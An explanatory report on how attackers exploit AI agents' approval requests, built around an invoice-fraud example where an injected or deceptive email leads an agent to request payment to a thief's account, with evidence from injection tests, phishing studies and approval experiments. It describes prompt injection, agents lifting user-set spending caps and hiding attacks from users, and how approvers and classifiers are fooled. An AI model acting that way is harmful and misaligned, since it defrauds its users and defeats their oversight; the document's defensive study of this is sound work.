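# How attackers can use an AI agent's approval requests to deceive the people who approve them

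## How an agent's approval request can carry an outsider's intent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools to take actions, such as sending email, paying invoices, editing files or running commands on a computer. Companies rarely let an agent do all of this alone. When a task requires an action beyond the agent's authority, the agent sends an approval request, a message asking for permission, and waits for an answer. The approver, who allows or refuses the request, is usually a person, but in some products it is a second AI model.

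Approvals exist to catch an agent's mistakes. They also help protect the company's money and data from attackers, but they are weaker at this than they look. An agent gets much of its information about a task from emails, web pages and documents that outsiders wrote. An attacker who controls one of these may get the agent to file a plausible request for a harmful action. The approver then receives a request that serves the attacker from a system they use every day and have mostly found reliable. The software-security nonprofit OWASP calls the general problem "human-agent trust exploitation" and includes it in its catalogue of agent risks, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

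### From request to action

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) justifies limiting an agent's authority by comparing the agent to a customer service worker. The worker can give out refunds and gift cards, and deals with strangers, some of whom lie. The employer expects some lies to succeed, so its software caps refunds and flags suspicious mail. OpenAI recommends that anyone who deploys an agent build the controls that a human in the same job would work under.

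A spending cap has to be kept where the agent cannot change it. PYMNTS reported in *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) that nine of ten frontier models tested at Cornell Tech and Yale bypassed user-set policies and lifted spending caps.

Fixed limits are not enough, because a user cannot list in advance every permission a task will need, and whether a given deletion or payment is fine often depends on facts that no rule mentions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) makes this argument for keeping people involved. The paper surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Devin. Fifteen (71%) had runtime approval, meaning that users approve or reject individual operations as they come up.

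Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions on several of its plans would run in a mode where an automated classifier, instead of the user, reviews each action. The agent may still ask the user directly when the classifier blocks an action, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Fewer requests therefore reach a person, but those that do are more likely to be difficult.

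To act, an agent first composes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to use with it. A call to a payment tool, for example, might give a payee, an account number and an amount. A policy determines whether the call may run, must stop or needs approval. If it needs approval, the system shows the approver a description of the call, and the approver answers. The system executes the call only if a further check finds that the answer counts as permission for that call. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, locate the possible failures in what the approver sees, what the approver's device signs and what the system executes afterwards. They also point out that in some designs the agent itself writes the text on the approval screen, so the approver permits a description rather than the call.

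### A supplier's new bank details

Consider a company whose accounts-payable agent reads incoming mail, matches invoices to orders and prepares payments. It can pay small invoices to known accounts. Anything larger, or anything that goes to a new account, needs a yes from a finance manager. One morning the manager gets this:

| Payment approval needed | |
|---|---|
| Payee | Tarnbeck Packaging (existing supplier) |
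| Amount | €48,200.00 |
| Account | ending 7730 (last payment: ending 2215) |
| Invoice | November delivery, matches purchase order |
| Agent's reason | The supplier's bank details have changed. I have updated the payment to the new account. The invoice is due on Friday. |
| | Approve / Refuse |

Nearly everything in the request is true. The company ordered the packaging, the invoice is genuine, the money is due, and it will go to the account shown. But the supplier has not changed its bank. The agent took the new account number from an email written by someone other than the supplier, and account 7730 belongs to that person.

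In business email compromise, a message that seems to come from a colleague or supplier leads an employee to send money or data. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails that impersonated chief executives and asked accounts-payable departments to pay nearly $50,000, with a forwarded thread and a fabricated invoice as support. A manager who opened such an email could notice an odd sender address or strange phrasing. If an agent reads the email and asks the manager to approve the payment, the approval screen shows a tidy one-line summary in the house style, without those clues.

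### Hijacked agents and duped agents

An email can produce that request by two quite different routes.

One of them is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. Language models take in the user's instructions and the contents of an email as one stream of text, and nothing guarantees that they keep the two apart. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions in this way is called a hijacked agent. In the supplier case, the email would tell the agent to swap the account number and give an innocent explanation.

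Attackers have begun to try this outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a closer parallel, a campaign that the email security firm Sublime Security observed on October 22. The messages were conventional invoice fraud for about $88,000, aimed at financial controllers, but they also carried text, invisible to a human reader, that told any email agent to pass the message on towards accounts payable. The fraud could therefore succeed by deceiving either the controller or the agent. When Sublime tried the message on several models, some never surfaced the hidden text, some put it in their summaries, and some recognized it and advised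 reporting the email.

The other route needs no injection. The attacker writes in the email that the supplier has moved to a new bank and gives the new account number, as real suppliers sometimes do. An agent that believes this is a duped agent, one that still serves its user but accepts an attacker's false story and passes it on. The story is the pretext, the false reason that makes a harmful action look legitimate. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, found that they have much the same blind spots that fraudsters have long exploited in people.

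OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks it sees on AI agents increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by deceit, more than crude commands. One such attack, which outside researchers reported to the company in 2025, was an email that read like a routine follow-up on a staff restructuring. It made false claims about what the assistant had permission to do and gave the assistant steps to carry out. The attack worked half the time in testing. OpenAI says that detecting such an attack with a filter that sorts malicious text from ordinary text is the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

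The distinction between a hijacked agent and a duped one still matters to someone designing an approval, because some defenses work against only one of them. A common safeguard compares each action with what the user asked for. That can stop a hijacked agent from forwarding the payroll file, but it will do little about the duped accounts-payable agent, because the manager does want Tarnbeck paid and the agent appears to be paying Tarnbeck.

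An agent's suspicion may not help either if the agent has no independent way to check a claim. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study in which researchers attacked working agents, two agents received an email claiming that their owner's account had been compromised. Both identified it as social engineering and refused. They then confirmed this by asking the owner through the same account, where the attacker would have answered if the warning had been genuine.

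### How often agents fall for it

Three tests from 2026 give current rates. They measure different things, and it matters who paid for them.

The lowest figures come from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, and published in August. The testers ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, and an average of 0.09% succeeded with the extra safeguards switched off. The rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 5.83% with that product's automatic review and 19.03% with full access. Anthropic paid for the test and its models did best, which is a reason for some caution. However, the testers kept the scenarios from Anthropic and had tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, which seemingly should not have favored Claude. OpenAI has since released a newer version of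 its automatic review. Ten tries at one scenario are not ten independent pieces of evidence, and zero successes in 72 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of around 4%.

The largest body of data comes from a public competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or roughly 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of it. An agent that can hide an attack in its final message can presumably also hide one in the "reason" field of an approval request.

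Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since participants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The models they tested are also old by now. On a Gray Swan injection test, the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 tries fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. But average rates obscure weaknesses in particular scenarios. Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, still failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, so a patient attacker could find openings.

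Neither test provides much evidence about duped agents. The best evidence on them comes from *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026), a benchmark built by a team at Carnegie Mellon University. The team excluded explicit instruction overrides and fake system messages, so the emails had to persuade the agent. It first gave six email agents phishing emails from public collections, and the agents detected every one and complied with none. Then the team refined its emails against each agent's responses. Over 180 trials with the refined emails, the agents missed 51 and complied with 21. The team also tried a common set of such emails on nine other agents, four of which detected fewer than 10% and complied with more than 45%.

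A company that tests its agent on old phishing emails will therefore learn very little. Results also depend heavily on the model, and Claude Sonnet 5 caught every email in all six refined sets. Tan and colleagues found that agents tended to catch messages that appealed to authority or urgency, and more often missed messages that posed as the next step in work already under way. An email with new bank details for a genuine invoice is an example of the second type.

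These numbers are rough. Many of the reported rates are multiples of one twelfth, which implies about a dozen phishing emails for each combination of agent and attack. The benchmark also scores the action the agent chose and the reply it drafted, not what happened afterwards. And every test email stood alone. A fraudster who has broken into a supplier's real mailbox can write from the right address, in the right thread, and I expect any agent to find that harder.

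### The chain of conditions

Fooling the agent is only the start. For the €48,200 to leave the company, four things have to happen in order: the email hijacks or dupes the agent, the agent files the request, the manager says yes, and the payment takes effect. The probability of harm is the product of the four:

P(harm) = P(agent fooled) × P(request, once fooled) × P(yes, once requested) × P(effect, once approved)

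Some invented numbers illustrate how the attack's chance of success depends on the agent. Suppose the email fools the agent 45% of the time, a rate that the weakest agents in AgentPhishing exceeded, and half of those cases lead to an approval request. Suppose also that the manager approves 86% of these requests, based on Anthropic's finding that its paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If 90% of approved payments go through before anyone recalls them, the attack succeeds about 17% of the time. With an agent that falls for only 2% of attempts, the success rate drops to about 0.8%.

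Even a 0.8% success rate per attempt is a risk, because attackers can easily send many emails. If attempts were independent, a hundred would give the attacker a better than even chance of at least one payment.

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the risk, and a designer can work on whichever is easiest to reduce. But the factors shouldn't be measured separately and their averages multiplied, because each probability is conditional on the steps before it. A story that has already fooled the agent is more convincing than most, so it will probably be more likely to fool the manager too. An approver who catches nine in ten of all bad requests might catch far fewer of the ones that a careful agent lets through. The second factor is also largely unknown, because none of the three tests measured how often a fooled agent goes on to ask for approval.

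### Four ways an approval can go wrong

The third and fourth links of the chain can fail in several ways, and the supplier payment can illustrate all of them.

| Failure | In the supplier case |
|---|---|
| A truthful display with a false reason | The screen shows €48,200 to account 7730, and that payment is what runs. The supplier never changed its bank. |
| A display that misdescribes the action | The screen shows the supplier's old account. The payment goes to account 7730. |
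| An approval reused for another action | The manager approves a correct payment to the old account. The system accepts the same approval for a payment to account 7730. |
| A yes won by volume | The agent files the request again and again, or buries it among dozens of others, until the manager approves it. |

The remedy for a misdescribed action is a trusted card, an approval screen generated from the pending action itself by software the agent cannot alter. The remedy for a reused approval is binding, a technical guarantee that an approval permits only the exact action shown. Attackers can also send many requests until the person approves one, as they do with repeated login confirmations in MFA fatigue. Limiting the number of requests makes this harder.

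None of this addresses a request that displays the action truthfully but gives a false reason for it, which makes that the central case. The manager sees the real amount and the real account, and still approves the payment. Kodathala and colleagues built a defense against the other failures. In their trials, it stopped substituted and reused approvals, but flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver. They acknowledge that a person can still approve a harmful action that the screen displays truthfully, and their threat model excludes people who do so knowingly. The finance manager's position is slightly different, because she knows exactly what the action is but doesn't know that it is harmful.

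More detail about the payment would not help the manager much. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that, in agent approvals generally, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. A payment to account 7730 looks the same whether the supplier opened that account or a thief did. The manager would have to know who supplied the account number, but the request contains only the agent's statement that the details "have changed".

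## What phishing, payment fraud and MFA fatigue show about approvers

Fraudsters were tricking employees into allowing harmful actions long before companies had AI agents. There is now a large body of evidence from these frauds on how people decide when a plausible request interrupts other work. The most useful evidence concerns phishing, where a deceptive message gets someone to open a link or give away a password, along with business email compromise and MFA fatigue. Each of these frauds differs somewhat from an agent's approval request, and the differences determine which of the numbers a designer can use.

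### Who clicks and who reports

Many employers send harmless imitation phishing emails to their own staff and count the clicks. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) sent one such email to each of 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. 10.4% clicked the link and 9.6% reported the email to the security team. Training beforehand made no significant difference to either figure.

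The difficulty of the email mattered more. The researchers rated each email on the Phish Scale, a method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An email is rated harder if it has fewer visible clues, such as spelling mistakes or a suspicious link, and if its subject fits the recipient's ordinary work. Easy emails drew clicks from 7.0% of recipients, medium ones from 8.7%, and hard ones from 15.0%. The Tarnbeck request would be very hard by this standard, because the approval screen has none of the usual clues and paying Tarnbeck is part of the manager's job.

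Even when the click rate was 15%, the 85% of employees who did not click had not necessarily detected the phishing. Given the overall figures, at least 80% of employees neither clicked nor reported. Some of them presumably recognized the email as phishing and deleted it, while others may have been busy, uninterested or behind on their mail. Ignoring a phishing email keeps the company safe, but ignoring an approval request leaves a task unfinished, so the manager has to answer sooner or later. The click rate therefore probably understates how often an approver would accept an equally convincing deceptive request.

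Other sources give quite different rates. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* pools data from almost a hundred contributors. Its median click rate in simulated campaigns was 1.4% for email and 2% for voice and text messages, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. For real attacks, Cyentia Institute's *Exposing Human Risk* estimates that in a company of 1,000 people, 48 click at least one phishing email in a year and nine click two or more. These figures are compatible with the ones from the financial technology firm because they measure different things: the typical campaign, the average employee, and a year of real phishing that reached the inbox. These sources don't provide a single "human error rate" for a risk model, because the rate depends too much on the lie.

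In the field study, Rozema and Davis also found that half of the reports arrived within 21 minutes. In 36% to 55% of campaigns, depending on the training group, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked. An early report lets a security team remove the email from everyone else's inbox. An agent's request usually goes to a single approver, who gets no warning from a colleague.

### Rare attacks are easier to miss

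People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a study of how to help radiologists overcome it, cites earlier evidence from an artificial baggage-screening task, in which cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. The paper notes that trained radiologists and transportation security officers are also susceptible. Habit is part of the explanation in some circumstances, because people who almost always answer "nothing there" start to give that answer faster, sometimes before they have finished looking.

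*So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) found that a heavy email load and a low proportion of phishing can both influence how people classify messages. Participants' detection was near chance throughout, yet they were overconfident and did not find the task especially difficult. An approver's feeling of having checked carefully is therefore weak evidence that they did.

As agents get better at resisting attacks, harmful requests become rarer, and the prevalence effect makes approvers more likely to miss those that remain. This is one reason the factors in the chain of conditions can't be measured separately and multiplied.

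In the baggage figures, the share of bags with a target fell by a factor of 50 and the miss rate rose by a factor of four, so missed targets per thousand bags still fell by a factor of about 12. If approvals behaved the same way, a more robust agent would still be well worth having, but it would reduce the harm by much less than its test results suggest. In practice, harmful requests are probably far rarer than one in a hundred, and we can't tell from the baggage figures how much further the miss rate rises at that point. The figures do suggest that a trial in which half the requests are harmful will overstate how well approvers perform in practice.

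### What AI-written messages have changed

Phishing was easier to recognize when it was badly written or obviously sent in bulk. Language models can now write fluent messages tailored to each recipient. Phishing aimed at a particular person or organization is called spear phishing.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had one group of participants rate emails that a language model wrote using public social media data, and another group rate archived phishing emails. Participants found the AI-written emails more realistic and less suspicious. Among the 35 AI-written emails, they were less suspicious of those that were more personalized (a correlation of −0.49) and those whose sender seemed more credible (−0.44). Seven of the ten most suspicious emails had weak personalization, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. The study measured ratings rather than clicks, and people rating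 emails are presumably more alert than people clearing an inbox.

Data from real attacks are less dramatic so far. According to a summary by the email security company Mimecast, the 2026 Verizon report found that the volume of AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled, but phishing's success rate against organizations had not yet measurably risen. Its data end in November 2025, however, and models have improved a great deal since then.

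So far, AI has plausibly done more to make good lies easier to produce than to make them more convincing. An unskilled fraudster can now send a thousand finance managers the kind of convincing email that once took a skilled one an afternoon's research for each recipient. An agent's approval requests are also fluent and tailored to the recipient, and the attacker doesn't have to do any research because the agent already has access to the purchase order, the due date and the house style.

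### How a supplier fraud works

Business email compromise is the closest precedent for the Tarnbeck case. Victims reported losing $3 billion to it in 2025 in complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), more than to any other cybercrime except investment fraud, at $8.6 billion. CyberScoop reports that victims of business email compromise sent most of the money by wire transfer. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) puts total reported losses from cybercrime at more than $20 billion. The true losses are presumably higher, since not every victim files a complaint.

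A fraud against the city of Baltimore followed the usual order of events. In December 2024, someone posing as an employee of a city contractor submitted a false supplier contact form in Workday, the business software that held the contractor's account. Security Affairs' *Fraudster stole over $1.5 million from city of Baltimore* recounts that an accounts-payable employee approved the form without proper verification, although some details were wrong. The fraudster then tried repeatedly to change the contractor's bank details, and in January 2025 supplied a fake voided check, a common way of documenting an account. Two more employees later approved the change without verifying the documents.

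Baltimore sent $1.52 million to the wrong account. It recovered $721,236 and lost $803,384, according to CBS News' *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds*. City officials told The Baltimore Banner that the receiving bank had raised the alarm because the company's name did not match the account holder's.

Three people gave their approval, and a comparison of two names revealed what they had missed. The officials also said that the employees had broken no city policy and that the fraudster had submitted all the proper documents. The inspector general criticized the department for lacking safeguards to verify supplier information and for not adopting corrective measures after earlier frauds. Both accounts can be true, because the employees seem to have checked that the paperwork was complete, but nobody checked whether the information in it was true.

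The last two approvers are especially similar to someone who approves an agent's requests. They were asked to approve a change to a known contractor's bank details after a colleague had accepted the false contact details. The earlier approval probably made the later request more credible. Designers should therefore be suspicious of small administrative changes, such as a new contact address for a supplier, that look harmless when the agent asks for them but can later make a payment request look legitimate.

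#### Authority, urgency and an existing relationship

Fraudsters often pose as a senior person, set a deadline or exploit an existing business relationship. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarizes a 2018 study by Williams, Hinds and Joinson of nine simulated phishing emails that a large UK public organization had sent to about 62,000 employees. Cues of authority and urgency both increased the click rate, and authority had the stronger effect. But when the researchers asked employees how they judged emails, the employees mentioned things like whether the sender was authentic. People can be swayed by cues quite different from the ones they believe they check.

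Authority works because an employee who questions a genuine instruction from the chief executive risks embarrassment or worse, while the harm from obeying a false one is uncertain and falls mostly on the company. Urgency takes away the time to check and makes delay feel like a mistake.

When an attacker exploits an existing relationship, as in the Tarnbeck case, most of the story is true. An employee who checks the request against the company's records will find that nearly everything matches, and each match makes the one new item seem more credible. The Phish Scale result is consistent with this, since emails with few clues and a subject close to the recipient's work drew about twice as many clicks as emails that were easy to recognize as phishing.

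The agents in Tan and colleagues' benchmark had the same trouble with messages that fitted work already under way, so agents and people may share this weakness. If so, an agent that screens mail before a person approves will remove the crude attempts but pass on those that people also tend to miss.

### MFA fatigue

Multi-factor authentication requires more than a password to log in. In the simplest version, an app on the user's phone shows a prompt and the user presses a button to approve the login. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes how an attacker who has the password can generate hundreds of prompts in a short period, until the user presses accept by accident or just to make them stop.

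The best-known case of MFA fatigue is the intrusion at Uber in September 2022. Uber's *Security update* (2022) gives the company's account, written during its investigation. The attacker had probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web, after malware infected the contractor's own device. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The requests kept the attacker out at first, but the contractor eventually accepted one.

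That one approval let the attacker reach several other employees' accounts and, through them, gain elevated permissions in a number of tools. The attacker posted a message to a company-wide Slack channel, downloaded some internal messages, and accessed or downloaded information from a tool the finance team used to manage invoices. Uber had found no sign that the attacker reached the systems behind its apps or changed its code.

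The attacker gave a somewhat different account. According to HALOCK's *Uber is taken for a ride by a hacker again*, the attacker said they had texted an employee, pretending to be from corporate IT, and persuaded the employee to reveal a password. If so, the attacker used a pretext as well as persistence.

*Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022), a Microsoft post by the company's then director of identity security, reports that about 1% of users approve an unexpected prompt on the first try. The post doesn't describe the studies behind this number. At that rate, an attacker who had the passwords of 100 employees and sent each of them one prompt would have about a 63% chance of getting in, if the employees decided independently. The figure also leaves out the effect of persistence, which succeeded at Uber. Attackers continued to use the method afterwards. The security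 company DomainTools, in a summary of Verizon's 2025 report, notes that repeated login prompts featured in 14% of social engineering incidents.

#### Number matching

The standard remedy for MFA fatigue is number matching. The login screen displays a two-digit number, and the user has to type it into the app on their phone. If an attacker started the login, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the user doesn't know what to type. *Number Matching in Multifactor Authentication* (2023), guidance from the Western Australian government's security operations centre (WA SOC), points out that sending more prompts doesn't help the attacker, because each has its own number. The attacker would have to contact the user separately and talk them into entering the number.

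Weinert reported that number matching, combined with showing the app and approximate location of the login, eliminated MFA fatigue attacks in live customer environments. He gave no counts, and Microsoft was recommending its own product. Still, the claim is credible because a tired or careless tap is no longer enough to complete the login. Microsoft later made number matching standard for push notifications in its app, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*.

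Number matching is probably the clearest success in this area. It worked by changing what people had to do to approve a login, and did not depend on them becoming more careful.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

The frauds resemble an agent's approval request in some respects and differ from it in others.

| | Fraudulent email | Unwanted login prompt | Approval request from a fooled agent |
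|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends it | An outsider who imitates a known contact | The company's real login system | The company's real agent |
| What the person can know unaided | Whether the message fits their work | Whether they are logging in | Whether the task is familiar, often not whether the action is right |
| If the person does nothing | Usually no harm | No harm | The task stops |
| What another attempt costs | One more email | One more login attempt | One more email or web page, or nothing if the agent asks again by itself |
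| What software can examine beforehand | The message and its sender | The place, device and app | The exact action and the material that led to it |

The most obvious difference from email fraud is that the request really does come from the company's agent. In this respect, it is more like the login prompts in an MFA fatigue attack than a phishing email. Uber's contractor also received real prompts from a real system, but an attacker had triggered them. Advice to "check who it's from" is therefore useless in both cases.

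An agent can also tailor its request more closely than most fraudsters can. The AI-written emails in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* used public social media, whereas an accounts-payable agent draws on the company's own orders and past payments.

Attackers can also repeat a request with little effort. Persistence worked against the Uber contractor, and the Baltimore fraudster made several attempts before the bank change went through. A hijacked agent could resubmit a refused request with a new explanation or split it into smaller ones. For login prompts, WA SOC passes on CISA's advice to investigate denials, because an unexpected prompt usually means that someone has the user's password. Similarly, when an approver refuses an agent's request, someone should find out what the agent had read before making it, and the next approver should be able to see that a colleague has already refused.

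#### Why number matching does not carry over

Approvals could include number matching, with the manager typing the last four digits of the account before a payment goes ahead. This would prevent an accidental click and might slow down a manager who was approving requests by habit. It would not stop the Tarnbeck payment, because the account shown on the screen, ending in 7730, is the thief's, and the manager would simply copy those digits.

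Number matching works for logins because users already know whether they are logging in, and having to enter the number makes them use that knowledge. The finance manager has no comparable knowledge about the supplier's bank account, so she can enter the number correctly without learning who owns the account.

Someone who works alongside an agent is a partial exception, because they know what they just asked it to do. Requiring them to state that task before approving a request could catch a hijacked agent that had strayed from it, but not a duped agent.

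The number also reaches the user through a login screen that the user opened and the attacker doesn't control, and a payment approval would need a similar safeguard. For a change of bank details, the equivalent would be confirmation from the real supplier that the attacker can't provide, such as an answer to a call on a phone number the company already had. Typing back a value from the agent's request wouldn't be equivalent, because the value comes from the same source as the request.

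#### How persuasive the agent's reason might be

An approval request also includes an argument for saying yes, usually a short one. The best recent evidence on how well AI systems argue is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with either a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

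The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of people they were compared with. Elite debaters, who included four world champions and had helped choose the topics, moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

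The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they gave. They wrote almost 300 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the AI systems did no better than debaters who had received coaching. Accuracy seems to have mattered little, since accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants were largely unable to tell when their partner's claims were false.

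These experiments measured opinions and small donations, not approvals. Participants' jobs did not depend on their answers, and they had no records to consult. A finance manager reading two lines on a screen is in a very different situation from someone chatting about policy for 15 minutes. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up survey five to ten months later, but this does little to protect approvers, who need to be persuaded only long enough to approve a payment.

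The findings suggest caution about a popular button that lets an approver ask the agent for more explanation. It may well be a safeguard when the agent has made an honest mistake, but a hijacked agent can use the conversation to make more claims that the approver has no independent way to test. A duped agent would do the same while believing its claims. Limiting the agent's reason to a short, fixed space would remove some of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues observed. Nobody seems to have tested whether this improves actual approvals, and it could backfire if it also cut out details that an approver needs.

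#### What software can do with a request

Companies have some advantages against deceptive agent requests that they lack against phishing and phone fraud. A phishing email takes effect as soon as someone opens the link, and a fraudulent phone call may leave almost no trace. An agent's request has to pass through the company's own software before anything happens. That software can record what the agent read and requested, delay the action, and check the details against other information. Banks and email providers do some of this for older frauds, but they see only their own part of the transaction, while the company running the agent can see all of the agent's steps.

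In Baltimore, the receiving bank could see that the names did not match after three employees had approved the earlier steps. If the city had made this simple comparison before it paid, it could have avoided the entire loss.

Delaying a payment can also help if someone reports the fraud or checks the account in the meantime. In Rozema and Davis's study, 90% of the reports came within 18.8 hours. A company that held every first payment to a new account for a day would have time to receive most warnings of that kind, for example from another employee who had received the same false notice. But if the attacker wrote only to the agent, no employee will have seen the email to report it, so the delay will help only if the company uses it to check the account with someone other than the agent.

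## How often people catch a harmful request from an agent

Phishing and payment fraud give only indirect evidence about agents. In 2026, several teams studied approvals more directly, some by planting harmful requests and others by asking people how they answer real ones. It helps to compare the results by catch rate, the share of harmful requests that approvers refuse, and false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests they refuse. A catch rate means little without the false refusal rate, because someone who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100% but gets no work done.

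### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic published the largest controlled study in August 2026 to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

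Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the harmful command. Allowing only for sampling error, the refusal rate for such testers is between roughly 12% and 16%. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

The testers added very little to what the classifier caught. They refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, or about 5%, which is well below their overall catch rate. A company that had both the classifier and a typical tester check every command would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Six is a small number, but the result fits the earlier warning about multiplying average rates, because the commands that got past one check were also harder for the other.

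The opposite order, in which the agent asks the user to allow an action that the classifier has blocked, is also risky. The testers approved 800 of the 937 blocked commands, but they didn't know about the block. A user who does know will presumably be more careful.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit may explain the drop, but testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

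The 13.6% figure may underestimate or overestimate how often people catch harmful requests in real work. The testers weren't risking their own codebase, which probably made them less careful, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, and it reports no false refusal rate from the experiment for either the testers or the classifier. The comparison is incomplete without those rates, although the difference in catch rates is so large that the classifier would have to refuse a great many harmless commands to cancel out its advantage.

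### Why users refuse 39% of plans but 3% of permission prompts

In production, Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 3% figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

That may be true, but the 3% is not a catch rate. If a share *h* of all requests is harmful, the overall refusal rate is

refusal rate = *h* × catch rate + (1 − *h*) × false refusal rate

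If one request in 1,000 is harmful, users who catch every harmful request would have an overall refusal rate only a tenth of a percentage point higher than if they caught none. Users who refuse 3% of requests could therefore be catching all of the harmful ones or none of them.

The production figure also covers only the prompts that users still see, so it leaves out many cases where users had grown tired of answering. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered a whole interpreter, such as Python, which can run almost anything. Sixty-two percent of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

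Plans differ from permission prompts in more than how much attention users give them. A user who refuses a plan is often just steering the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems distinguish between refusing a single action and rejecting a whole approach. A permission prompt usually lets the user refuse only the action, and by then the user may already have accepted the approach.

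Users also know more about plans than about commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers why they interrupt their coding agents. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers can judge a plan by comparing it with what they wanted, but to judge a command they may have to work out what it does to a system they can't fully see.

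If this is right, asking people to approve a plan could help against a hijacked agent whose plan departs from the user's task, but not against a duped one.

### What developers say about their own approvals

Many developers who carefully review their agents' code still often approve some types of agent action without close review. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they did this for seven types of action. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type without close review. The rate among the other developers was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

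"At least one of seven" somewhat overstates the problem. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Skimming a request also isn't always a mistake, for example when the agent works in an isolated environment where it can do little damage.

Developers who knew about the danger did not seem to review requests more carefully. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who give their agents more freedom may simply come across more incidents, so the result doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. But it is a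 reason to doubt that a company can get employees to review requests carefully by telling them about frightening incidents.

Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of what changed in a file, less often approved requests without scrutiny for four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. All of these answers are self-reported, and the sample is not representative. The team kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, suspiciously fast and otherwise doubtful ones.

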